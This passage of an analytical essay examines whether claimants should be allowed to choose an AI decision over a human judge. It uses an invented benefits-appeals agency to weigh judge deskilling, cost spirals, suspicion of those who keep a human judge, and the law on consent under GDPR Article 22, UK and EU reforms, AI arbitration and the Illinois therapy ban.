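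The study has serious limits, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations in the second period. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of the inspection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published objections and adds that two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced ones, did not fall significantly. This objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, whose detection rate hardly changed, than for the total number of adenomas, which fell from 0.54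 to 0.43 per examination.

Another of the study's results is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software. The difference could be due to chance, but a heavier workload or a change in patients may also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no evidence of such a loss. It followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after the centre had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according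 to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the study continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the study's authors developed the software and that the study did not include beginners. That gap matters for a group that wants to keep human judges, because the group has to replace those who retire. Experienced judges might keep their skills for years while their successors never acquire them.

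Experiments outside medicine mostly find some loss of skill, but they cover very short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After only 10 to 15 minutes, people who had used an AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, although they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

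The results also depend on how people use the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics left high-school students worse at working alone, while a tutor with more structured support largely avoided the problem. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill. According to the paper, the recent experiments do not establish a lasting loss.

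All these studies concern people who work with an AI and then have to manage without it. A judge whose claimants opt out is in a different position, because he or she never sees those cases and decides the rest without AI. The Polish doctors are more like a judge who uses AI to summarise files and check sums, which even a strict right to human judgment allows. A group that banned opt-outs and gave every judge an AI assistant might therefore damage its judges' skills more than a group that allowed opt-outs and made judges work without one.

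Losing cases need not mean that each judge gets less practice, either. If a tenth of the claimants leave and the agency employs a tenth fewer judges, the remaining judges are as busy as before. Practice becomes scarce only when the group cannot reduce the number of judges any further. Suppose the invented agency needs at least 120 of its 400 judges to hear difficult appeals, check the AI's work and train newcomers, and that each must hear 150 cases a year to stay competent:

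human cases needed = 120 × 150 = 18,000 a year

highest tolerable share of opt-outs = 1 − (18,000 ÷ 100,000) = 82%

By the earlier estimate, 42,000 members might dissent, and all of them could leave without bringing the system near this limit. Keeping all 400 judges in practice would take 60,000 cases and lower the limit to 40%. The right number of judges depends partly on whether the group wants them only for hard cases and inspections or also wants them to be able to take over the whole system, which requires far more judges. If the agency ever had to switch off the AI, 120 judges working at their usual pace of 250 appeals a year could decide 30,000 appeals, and the other 70,000 claimants would have to wait.

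### Cost and delay

Hearing rooms, training and a core staff cost almost as much when few people use them as when many do. Suppose the agency's fixed costs are $30 million a year and each human case adds $200:

cost per human case = $200 + ($30 million ÷ number of human cases)

| Share of claimants who opt out | Human cases | Cost per human case | Total cost of human judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | $500 | $50 million |
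| 50% | 50,000 | $800 | $40 million |
| 80% | 20,000 | $1,700 | $34 million |
| 82% | 18,000 | $1,867 | $33.6 million |

The cost of each case rises steeply, but the total cost falls. Taxpayers don't pay more when someone opts out, provided the AI costs less than $200 a case. The remaining claimants don't necessarily wait longer either. If 30,000 people leave and all 400 judges stay, the queue gets shorter. Opt-outs become a financial problem when a ministry sets the judges' budget by the number of cases they hear, or charges claimants what a hearing costs.

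In that situation, some claimants' switch to the AI can lead others to switch. Suppose the ministry pays the agency $800 for each human case, which covers the full cost until half the claimants have left. After that, each $100 shortfall per case forces cuts that add a month to the wait for a hearing, and each extra month leads another 5% of all claimants to use the AI.

If 52% of claimants want the AI when the wait is normal, opt-outs rise slightly and settle at about 56%, and the wait grows by less than a month. If 55% want it, opt-outs keep rising. They first reach 58%, which raises the cost of each remaining case and lengthens the wait, so more people leave and the cost rises again. After seven rounds opt-outs reach 82%, and in the next round everyone left switches to the AI. In this second case, 45,000 claimants a year would have chosen a human judge at the normal waiting time, and they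 all lose the chance because 3,000 more people than in the first case preferred the AI.

These numbers are invented, but Bambauer and Risch's survey showed that people do respond to speed. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, cites long-standing complaints about how slowly the United States processes disability claims, and worries that governments will offer faster benefits to people who accept automated decisions.

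In the example, the financial tipping point comes at about 52.5%, well before the judges run short of practice at 82%. That tipping point exists only because of how the ministry pays for hearings, so a group that blamed dissenting members for the collapse would be holding them responsible for the ministry's decision.

### A changed mix of cases

The claimants who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample. On the earlier estimate, 24,000 of the 40,000 people whose appeals depend on calculations would opt out, but only 18,000 of the 60,000 whose appeals depend on personal circumstances. The judges would be left with 16,000 appeals about calculations and 42,000 about personal circumstances, so the share about personal circumstances would rise from 60% to 72%.

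Suppose a calculation takes a judge three hours and an appeal about personal circumstances takes six. The number of cases decided by judges would fall by 42%, but their hours of work would fall by only 37.5%. If the ministry cut the number of judges by 42% to match, each remaining judge would have about 8% more work.

The judges would also look worse at their job. Suppose they get 9% of the calculations wrong and 19% of the appeals about personal circumstances, for an overall error rate of 15%. After the opt-outs, their overall rate would rise to 16.2%, although no judge had become less careful. The AI's published error rate might fall, since a larger share of its cases would be easy. Claimants who compared the two rates might then choose the AI because of a difference that other people's choices had created.

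An experienced judge probably learns little from checking another household's income, so harder cases may be better practice. But a newcomer may need to start with simple appeals, which are the ones most likely to disappear.

Hiring experiments confirm that a new procedure can change who takes part, but not always in the same direction. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, applicants with weaker test scores were more likely to choose an AI interviewer. *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded, AI-evaluated interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and it mostly deterred women and the best-qualified. Avery and colleagues' results suggest that the recording may have put them off more than the AI did. An agency could not rely on either experiment to predict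 whether its strongest or weakest appeals would go to the AI, so it would have to check who actually left.

### Fewer reasoned rulings

When a judge decides an unusual appeal and explains why, other judges can use the explanation in similar cases, and future claimants can see how their own appeals are likely to be decided. If the claimant chooses the AI instead, no judge writes that ruling. Something similar has happened in United States courts over several decades, as more people have settled their disputes or taken them to private arbitration instead of going to trial.

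*The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. *The Visible Trial* (George and Yoon) shows that the decline continued, with trials resolving 4.2% of the civil cases filed in federal courts in the 1980s and 0.86% of those filed in the 2010s. State courts also held fewer trials. *A Cat without a Grin* (Galanter and Frozena, 2015) reports that civil trials in a sample of large counties fell from 22,451 in 1992 to 10,813 in 2005.

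Legal scholars disagree about how to measure the decline in trials. Burbank (2004), in *Keeping Our Ambition Under Control*, questions whether trials should be compared with all the cases that courts close. If people file many more lawsuits that were never likely to reach a trial, the trial rate falls even when nobody gives one up. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of trials fell too. According to Galanter and Frozena, federal courts began 5,802 civil trials in 1962 and 3,211 in 2012, when they closed about five times as many cases.

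Scholars disagree more sharply about what caused the decline and whether it is bad. Some of those whom George and Yoon discuss think courts have abandoned their job of deciding cases, and that people who cannot afford to hold out for a trial have to accept poor settlements. Others think the law is clear enough for the two sides to predict what a court would do and settle on that basis, so few trials are needed. ABA Journal's *Trials Down, Summary Judgments Up* relays a report that part of the decline comes from a big increase in summary judgments, in which a judge ends a case after deciding that it doesn't need a trial.

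Summary judgments weaken the comparison between opt-outs and the decline in civil trials. Judges who grant summary judgment often explain their decisions in writing, while juries usually give verdicts without reasons. George and Yoon found that judges resolved more than 60% of federal civil cases between 1980 and 2019 through rulings and dismissals before trial. So the United States may have lost most of its civil trials but much less of the guidance that judges provide.

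The history of federal civil trials is useful as a warning about which cases disappear. Galanter found that the typical trial used to concern an injury or other private wrong, and that civil rights cases later became more prominent. George and Yoon describe a worry that courts will develop the law only in areas where people still go to trial, because tried cases are not a random sample.

The same could happen in the appeals system. Suppose 20 appeals a year raise the question of how to count the income of fishing crews who are paid by the catch. If 18 of those claimants choose the AI, the judges see only two cases and may never settle the question. The way the AI handles the other 18 becomes the working rule, although no member of the group has considered whether it is right. The AI could write out its reasons, which a private settlement does not provide, but the group would still have lost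 some of its authority to decide what its rules mean.

This damage depends mostly on which people opt out, and very little on how many. One good ruling about fishing crews could guide every later decision about them, and 18,000 human cases a year would leave room for thousands of such rulings. The group could therefore still get the rulings it needs if 80,000 people opted out, but it could lose them if only 18 did and theirs were the cases that would have produced those rulings.

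### Political support for human judges

Public services with few users can be easy to cut. Pasquale imagines governments selling their city-centre courthouses and using the money to support a "rump judicial system", and cites a 2018 *Guardian* report that the sale of 126 court buildings had raised just £34 million. Opt-outs could lead to similar cuts in the appeals system by giving a minister an easy argument for them. At 80% opt-outs, the minister could point out that the cost of each human decision has risen to $1,700 and that the judges' error rate has gone up, without mentioning that the opt-outs caused both increases.

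Overworked judges may also decide cases so hurriedly that few people think the job worth saving. Pasquale describes a 2003 case in which an American court accepted that a member of an immigration appeals board had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. In a similar dispute in Australia, a judge held that 43 minutes was not long enough for a minister to consider two cases with more than 700 pages of material. Pasquale warns that officials who give each case less and less thought will eventually struggle to explain why a human should be involved.

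The only evidence for this channel is a set of plausible stories. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use an automated service become less willing to pay for the human one, and they might remain just as willing. Nina, the invented claimant who wants the AI for her own appeal and good judges for the future, would still vote for the judges' budget. Letting the most dissatisfied claimants leave could even reduce hostility to the judges, because someone who has to accept a human hearing and then loses has another reason to want the judges gone.

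Much of the effect on everyone else depends on whether people who opt out still see the human judges as theirs. A parent who takes one appeal to the AI may not think differently about the system. But if hardly anyone had met a judge in twenty years, or knew anyone who had, it would be harder to find people willing to defend the judges.

### Suspicion of those who stay

Opt-outs can also change what other people think of a claimant who asks for a judge. In a process called unraveling, each person who gives up a protection makes it harder or more suspect for others to keep it. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the law professor Scott Peppet applies this idea to personal information. He gives the example of drivers who let an insurance company monitor their driving in return for a discount of up to 25%. At first only careful drivers gain. But once enough of them have accepted a monitor, the company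 may assume that anyone who refuses is a bad driver and charge them more.

Economists illustrate the logic with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that a closed crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but faces heavy penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, since otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer. Silence then implies at most 99, so a seller with 99 also speaks up. The same reasoning applies to 98, then to 97, and so on until even the seller with one orange has no reason to stay silent. Nobody has forced the sellers to disclose the number, but buyers will assume the worst about any seller who keeps it private.

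Pasquale fears a similar process when governments offer people something in return for giving up the right to a human decision. Officials may wonder what those who refuse have to hide and why they are so eager to see a judge. Software could also come to treat refusal as a warning sign, without any official intending it, if people who keep their procedural rights cause the agency more trouble on average.

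In the appeals example, suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 claimants have made a false statement, and that all of them go to a judge because they think a person is easier to fool. Only honest claimants use the AI. As they leave, the share of liars among the remaining claimants grows:

| Honest claimants who opt out | Claimants who stay with the judges | Share of those who stay who have lied |
|---|---|---|
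| 0 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 70,000 | 14% |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

An honest claimant in the last row who wants to explain an illness to a person will face a judge who has good reason to doubt half the claimants. Some honest claimants will switch to the AI to avoid that suspicion, which gives the judge more reason to doubt those who remain.

This harm is different from a loss of capacity. With 20,000 cases, the 120 judges still have more than the 18,000 they need. They may be well funded and as skilled as ever, while people who ask for a human judge are treated with suspicion. Judges could also get too little practice in a system where nobody thought worse of a claimant for wanting a human judge. A group that relied only on a minimum number of human cases would miss the harm that suspicion does to claimants.

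Whether asking for a judge arouses suspicion depends on what the choice reveals. An orange seller's silence has only one plausible explanation, but claimants can want a judge for many reasons unrelated to lying. Most of Bambauer and Risch's respondents preferred a human when everything else was equal. As long as many honest people do, asking for a judge is weak evidence of lying. Liars might instead prefer the AI if they had heard that it never asked follow-up questions, and suspicion would then fall on the dissenting members who chose it.

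Opting out can affect people's prospects even when they do it for innocent reasons. In an experiment on hiring in Japan, reported in *Test-optional Admissions and Job Market Performance* (Gagnon, Uchikoshi and Yamagishi, 2026), employers saw it as a sign of lower ability when a job applicant's university had admitted them without requiring a test, especially if the university was lower-ranked. Those universities tend to enrol students from poorer families, who may suffer most.

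### Jabarian and Reshidi's three scenarios

*Choice as Signal*, by the economists Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, is the closest study of how choosing a human or an AI can count for or against someone. Chicago Booth summarises it in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. The paper draws on the same Philippine recruitment experiment in which 78% of those given a choice picked the AI interviewer. Jabarian and Reshidi combined the applicants' choices with records of whom the firm hired and how long they stayed, and built a model of how applicants choose. They used the model to compare three scenarios with a system that assigns interviewers at random.

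| Scenario | Employers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Lose, because they hire more poor matches | Gain overall, and more of them get jobs |
| Employers use the choice as evidence, and applicants don't know | Gain, because they hire more accurately | Stronger applicants gain and weaker ones lose |
| Employers use it, and applicants know | Gain slightly | Stronger applicants gain slightly and weaker ones still lose |

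In the first scenario, applicants pick the interviewer they expect will make them look better. Someone charming but disorganised might choose a human, while someone who freezes in front of strangers might choose the AI. Interview results become more flattering on average, and an employer who doesn't allow for this hires too many people. In the other two scenarios, the employer does allow for it and treats the choice itself as part of the evidence. Weaker applicants then end up worse off than if they had been given no choice, even when they know the employer is doing this and can choose more carefully.

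The best overall results came from simulations in which applicants went through both human and AI screening. Chicago Booth attributes this to better matches between applicants and jobs. Combined screening also seems to remove the problem of suspicion, because applicants make no choice from which an employer could draw conclusions. But it would not satisfy a claimant who wants to avoid human judgment altogether.

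These gains and losses come from a model, and hiring differs from appeals. An employer wants the best people and may use any lawful clue to find them. A benefits agency is supposed to decide whether a claimant meets the rules, and a preference for a judge is not evidence about the claimant's income or health. An agency that ignored this preference, as it should, would be in the first scenario. Its claimants would benefit from being able to choose, but some would choose whichever decision-maker was more likely to make a mistake in their favour, and the public would pay for the extra wrongful awards. The more those awards cost, the more tempted the agency would be to use the choice as evidence.

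Even an agency that resisted the temptation might struggle to keep its judges from drawing conclusions from a claimant's opt-out. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI but put more weight on their standardized tests when deciding whom to hire, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The recruiters seem to have read applications differently depending on who had conducted the interview. A judge who knows that every claimant waiting to be heard has turned down the AI may unintentionally do something similar.

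### Equal standing before the same judges

In the invented system, judges could keep their skills even if 82,000 people opted out, but a single opt-out may be enough to end strict equality before the same judges. If two neighbours miss the same deadline because of illness and one of them chooses the AI, they no longer have the same decision-maker, even if nobody else in the country has opted out.

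Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two legal scholars whom Pasquale discusses, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be subject to the same kind of judgment. The judge and the person being judged should both be able to think that their roles could have been reversed. On this view, human judgment has value even if it is no more accurate than an AI's. An AI cannot lose its income or go to prison, so a claimant who chooses to be judged by one leaves this arrangement. If the arrangement requires all members to submit to judgment by one another, a single opt-out is enough to break it.

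It is less clear that the first exception wrongs anyone. The neighbour who stays with the judge faces the same 15% risk as before and has turned down the same offer. Members have never been treated identically, because some of the 400 judges are stricter or more careful than others. Random assignment makes those differences easier to accept because nobody can arrange to get the better judge, and an offer open to everyone seems fair for a similar reason.

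That defence is weaker if some people cannot really use the offer. Claimants who understand the published error rates may move to the AI, while those who read poorly or distrust official letters stay with the judges, who are nearly twice as likely to make a mistake. The group's confident members would then have a more accurate system than the rest. A single opt-out does not create that division, but the division could exist long before 82% of claimants had left.

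Equality may therefore depend more on who opts out than on how many people do. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument depends on judges and other powerful people being subject to the process they run. If the judges, the ministry's senior officials and the members of the legislature all took their own families' appeals to the AI, those few hundred opt-outs could harm equal standing more than 50,000 by ordinary claimants.

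## Whether existing law lets a person consent to an AI decision

An agency that wants to offer opt-outs also needs to know whether a claimant can lawfully accept an AI decision. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways in which the law can protect something a person is entitled to:

- Under a property rule, nobody can take it without the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Most house sales work like this.
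- Under a liability rule, someone else can take it without consent by paying a price that a court or official sets. A government does this when it buys a house to make way for a road.
- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer. Voters, for example, may not sell their votes.

In the appeals example, a property rule would let the claimant give up the human judge for nothing or for whatever the agency offered. A liability rule would let the agency use the AI without asking if it paid the claimant an official price of, say, $300. If the right were inalienable, the case would go to a human judge whatever the claimant wanted.

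Calabresi and Melamed justify inalienability partly on the ground that a deal can hurt people outside it. In their example, Taney wants to sell land to Chase, a polluter, which would lower the value of Marshall's land next door. Marshall could pay Taney not to sell. But if the pollution reached thousands of Marshalls, each would hope that the others would pay, and the law might do better to forbid the sale. Calabresi and Melamed also accepted some paternalistic reasons for inalienability. A law that overrides consent may therefore protect the person who consents, other people, or both. A group that wants to keep its human judges can draw support only from laws that protect other people.

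### Consent under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The consent exception, Article 22(2)(c), is the closest thing in EU law to an opt-out from human judgment, although it permits an AI decision without obliging anyone to provide one.

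Consent has to be free, which is a problem for a benefits agency. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority asks for it. The agency could reduce the doubt by offering the judge and the AI on equal terms. If claimants who chose a judge had to wait four months longer for their rent money, a court might well find that the others had not freely chosen the AI. A cautious agency would ask the legislature for a statute that authorises AI decisions and gives claimants the choice.

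Appeals about illness are harder because the GDPR protects health data more strictly. Explicit consent can be enough here too, but Article 9 allows the EU or a member state to rule that people may not waive this protection by consenting. European law therefore already lets governments make part of the protection inalienable.

When someone consents to an automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR still requires the organisation to let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation cannot make them give up human review in advance.

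This safeguard would send some cases back to the judges. Suppose that 30,000 claimants choose the AI, 12,000 of them lose, and half of those who lose ask for a human. The judges would get 6,000 cases back, so the opt-outs would reduce their caseload by 24,000 instead of 30,000. Somebody would have thought the returning cases worth disputing, so they would probably be better practice than routine ones.

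The safeguards in Article 22 exist to protect the consenting person from a mistake or a choice they regret, so other members would benefit from them only by accident. Article 22 applies in the same way however many other people have consented. The last claimant to choose an AI decision over a judge's could therefore do so on the same terms as the first.

### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans automated decisions outside the three exceptions or only gives people a right they have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that if it is a ban, an organisation that automates a decision without an exception can be fined even if nobody is harmed. If it is a right to be invoked, the organisation may automate decisions until someone objects, but must keep another way of deciding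 for those who do.

Most scholars read the article as a ban. Some pointed out that the European Parliament's draft gave people a right to "object" to profiling and that the final version omits the word, which suggests that people are protected without having to act. One Austrian and two Dutch courts had also treated the article as a ban, without explaining why. Thouvenin and colleagues took the minority view, relying mainly on the article's purpose and on the AI Act that the EU was then drafting.

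The EU's Court of Justice sided with the majority in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It also held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

A claimant who explicitly consents can have an AI decision whether the court reads the law as a ban or as a right that claimants must invoke. The reading matters for claimants who do nothing, who stay with the judge under a ban but go to the AI if they have to invoke the right. Based on Bambauer and Risch's survey, that default could move 20,000 of the agency's 100,000 appeals, so the court's ruling may keep more appeals with human judges than any limit on consent would.

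The SCHUFA ruling could also apply to an agency that automated its appeals without admitting it. If the 400 judges nearly always signed what the AI recommended, a court might treat the recommendation as the real decision. The agency would then need the claimants' consent or a statute authorizing automated decisions, even though a judge had signed every ruling.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can make most significant decisions automatically without consent, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive information. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that in British law human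 review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and is also one of the duties an organisation owes to the person afterwards.

A British version of the agency could probably send many of the 40,000 appeals that depend on calculations to the AI without asking for consent. For appeals about illness, it would need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis. This is a little like a liability rule, except that the compensation for losing a human first decision is a right to human review instead of money.

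Online Civil Money Claims, an English court service, already works in a similar way. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes how, when people admit a debt but ask for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and anyone dissatisfied can ask a judge to reconsider. People who prefer an AI decision therefore get one without having to ask.

The EU is also considering changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this moved away from the general ban. The new wording would still have allowed automated decisions only under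 the same three exceptions, so it would have changed the article's tone more than its substance.

In the more important change, the Commission wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a bank, for instance, to automate loan decisions without asking applicants to consent.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the changes to Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to remove them, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" and kept both explicit consent and the right to human intervention. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Barczentewicz complained that the clarification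 about contracts had survived only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding like the articles.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime. The dispute has little bearing on people who want an AI decision, because the Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft both accept explicit consent. It matters more to people who would get an automated decision without choosing one.

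### Arbitration, where both sides must agree

In arbitration, the two sides to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, so neither can choose an AI without the other's agreement. If a builder wants software to decide a dispute over an unpaid bill and the customer wants a person, the builder has to persuade the customer.

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration, has developed an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing. As Meliniotis describes the process, each side submits its claims and evidence and then confirms that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision, known as an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it.

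Parties who choose this service still get a human decision, at least formally. Like the applicants who chose an AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, they have agreed only to extensive AI assistance.

If two companies agree to let an AI decide their dispute without a human, the Federal Arbitration Act, the main American arbitration law, might not cover the award. The law professor David Horton argued in *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) that it does not. The act dates from 1925, and some of its wording is hard to apply to software, such as the rule that a court can set aside an award because of an arbitrator's "corruption" or "misconduct". If Horton is right, the companies could still sign a contract to accept the AI's decision, but the winner could not use the act's quick procedure for turning an award into a court judgment.

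Meliniotis reaches a similar conclusion about English law for more philosophical reasons. The parties to an arbitration can give up many things, including the right to written reasons, but on this view they cannot give up a human author who accepts the decision as his or her own judgment and can answer for it. They also cannot remove the process so far from the courts' supervision that a judge would merely ratify an output. When a court enforces an award, the state uses force against the loser, and Meliniotis thinks it should do so only if a person takes responsibility for the judgment. This argument does not depend on AI making more mistakes than people.

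Courts already enforce results that no person has judged. A lease can tie the rent to an inflation index, and a tenant who refuses to pay the increase will lose in court even though a formula set the amount. Arbitration is different because an arbitrator decides who is right in a dispute, while the index only sets a price. Still, if both sides understand the AI and prefer it, it is not obvious why the state should enforce an agreement to use a formula but not an agreement to use an AI.

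Meliniotis also worries that human review will become a formality. An AI's summary determines which facts an arbitrator notices first, and an arbitrator who has read hundreds of adequate drafts has less and less reason to reconstruct a dispute from the documents. The arbitrator could turn from an author into an editor and then into "mere publisher". If that happened, requiring a human author would not protect the parties or anyone else's skill.

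Requiring both sides to agree protects each from having the other's choice imposed on it, but it doesn't protect people outside the dispute. If every builder and customer in a city agreed to use AI, local arbitrators would run out of work, and that loss would not matter under any rule about the two parties' consent. The appeals system is harder because the other 99,999 appellants have a stake in the judges but are not parties to the claimant's case.

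### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

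Under the act, therapists may use AI to help with their notes, but they need the client's written consent if that involves recording or transcribing a session. A client cannot consent to therapy from the AI itself, even if the client has seen a human therapist for years and found the AI more helpful. The ban applies to people and companies that provide or offer therapy, so someone who confides in a general chatbot at home does not break the law.

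The act's declared purpose is to protect therapy patients from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. It resembles the ban on patients hiring unlicensed surgeons and has the same justification, that people in distress are badly placed to check whether a provider is competent. When the governor signed it, state officials also welcomed its protection of therapists' jobs.

The Illinois act is a useful but limited precedent for a group that wants to keep human judgment. It shows that a legislature can reserve a type of judgment for humans and refuse to let individuals waive the rule. But its main justification is the client's own safety, and that justification would weaken if an AI proved safer than the average therapist. The ban applies however well a system performs, and the act includes no estimate of how many clients human therapists need to keep their skills. A defender of the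 judges could copy the law's form but would need a different reason for it.

### A right that claimants may not sell

Pasquale gives some of those reasons in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*. Due process is the American term for the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes away something a person is entitled to. Pasquale argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, it should include a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal. He also argues that no one should be able to trade these away in a significant dispute with government.

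In the central example, a state offers people who are about to receive disability benefits an extra $20 a month if they let the state and its contractors search their social media accounts for signs that they could work. A machine-learning program then decides whether they are fit to work. If it finds that they are, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal.

American law does not clearly settle whether a state could do this. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a government cannot grant people an entitlement while reserving the power to take it away without fair procedure. The $20 offer is different because the state would leave the original benefit alone and pay people separately to give up the procedure. Courts accept many such trades. Criminal defendants give up jury trials for lighter sentences, and unions in several states can waive the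 due process rights of the public employees they represent.

Courts sometimes stop a government from asking people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Pasquale draws on the legal scholar Daniel Farber's account of when courts should do this, and gives several reasons for blocking the $20 deal. Farber is generally more willing than Pasquale to let people trade their rights.

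The first is unequal information. The state may know how often its program is wrong, while the claimant usually does not. The extra payments come to $240 a year. If a wrongful termination cost the claimant $10,000, the deal would be a bad one as soon as it raised the risk of termination by more than 2.4 percentage points a year:

break-even added risk = $240 ÷ $10,000 = 2.4%

A claimant who doesn't know the error rate cannot make this calculation, and the rate can be high. In Michigan, an automated system called MIDAS accused more than 40,000 people of receiving benefits they were not entitled to, and 93% of the accusations were wrong.

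The second reason is need. Someone who cannot pay for food this week may accept $20 without thinking much about an appeal they might want next year. Both reasons concern the person who signs, and a soft paternalist could accept them. Publishing the error rate would solve much of the first problem, but the person would still need the money.

The remaining reasons concern other people. One is the risk of unraveling, in which people who refuse the deal come under suspicion. Such bargains may also change what the right means to the public. Pasquale thinks people should be able to see a human face when they deal with the state, and points out that soldiers at war may hide their faces but police officers do not. On this view, a benefits office that pays people to give up a human decision treats that decision as an expense, even if everyone who accepts the money is happy with it.

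Libertarians reply that the freedom to give up a right is one of the most important freedoms. A claimant who values the appeal can refuse the $20 and keep what they had before, while one who never expects to appeal can accept it and gain $240 a year. Forbidding the deal would cost the second claimant that money without helping the first.

Pasquale answers that the state also decides what people have before they choose. Legislators could keep the basic benefit low and attach the condition to every later improvement. Suppose they decide to help disabled people travel to medical appointments, but only if those people accept automated decisions in a wide range of future disputes. Anyone who refuses is then worse off than if the state had provided the transport unconditionally. This seems to me the main weakness of the libertarian reply, though the objection depends on a prediction about how legislators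 would behave.

Nobody is paying the claimant in the appeals example, the AI's error rate is public, and the claimant wants the AI because it makes fewer mistakes. Unequal information and need are therefore much weaker reasons to refuse the request. The effects on other claimants and on the meaning of the right are still reasons to refuse, but they would have to outweigh the higher risk of error that the claimant would face with a human decision.

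The law could also let people give up a right but not sell it. In many countries a person may donate a kidney but not sell one, an arrangement that the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin called "market-inalienability". Under a similar rule, an agency could let claimants choose the AI but could not offer them $20, or a faster decision, for doing so. That would remove the bargain that worries Pasquale most, but it would not answer the objection that a person should always make decisions as grave as whether to end someone's benefits.

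### Whether the right achieves its own aims

All these restrictions on consent assume that a human decision is worth protecting. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) doubts the value of the right in Article 22. The paper considers the reasons given for this right, from making decisions more accurate to protecting dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". To preserve human agency, Adams-Prassl would replace a general right to have a human in each decision with human involvement before, after and above the automated process.

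In the appeals system, people might decide which rules the AI applies, hear challenges to its decisions, and suspend it when its error rate rises. If this worked, forcing the claimant to see a judge would be hard to justify as a way of protecting the claimant, who would face a higher risk of error without being treated with more dignity.

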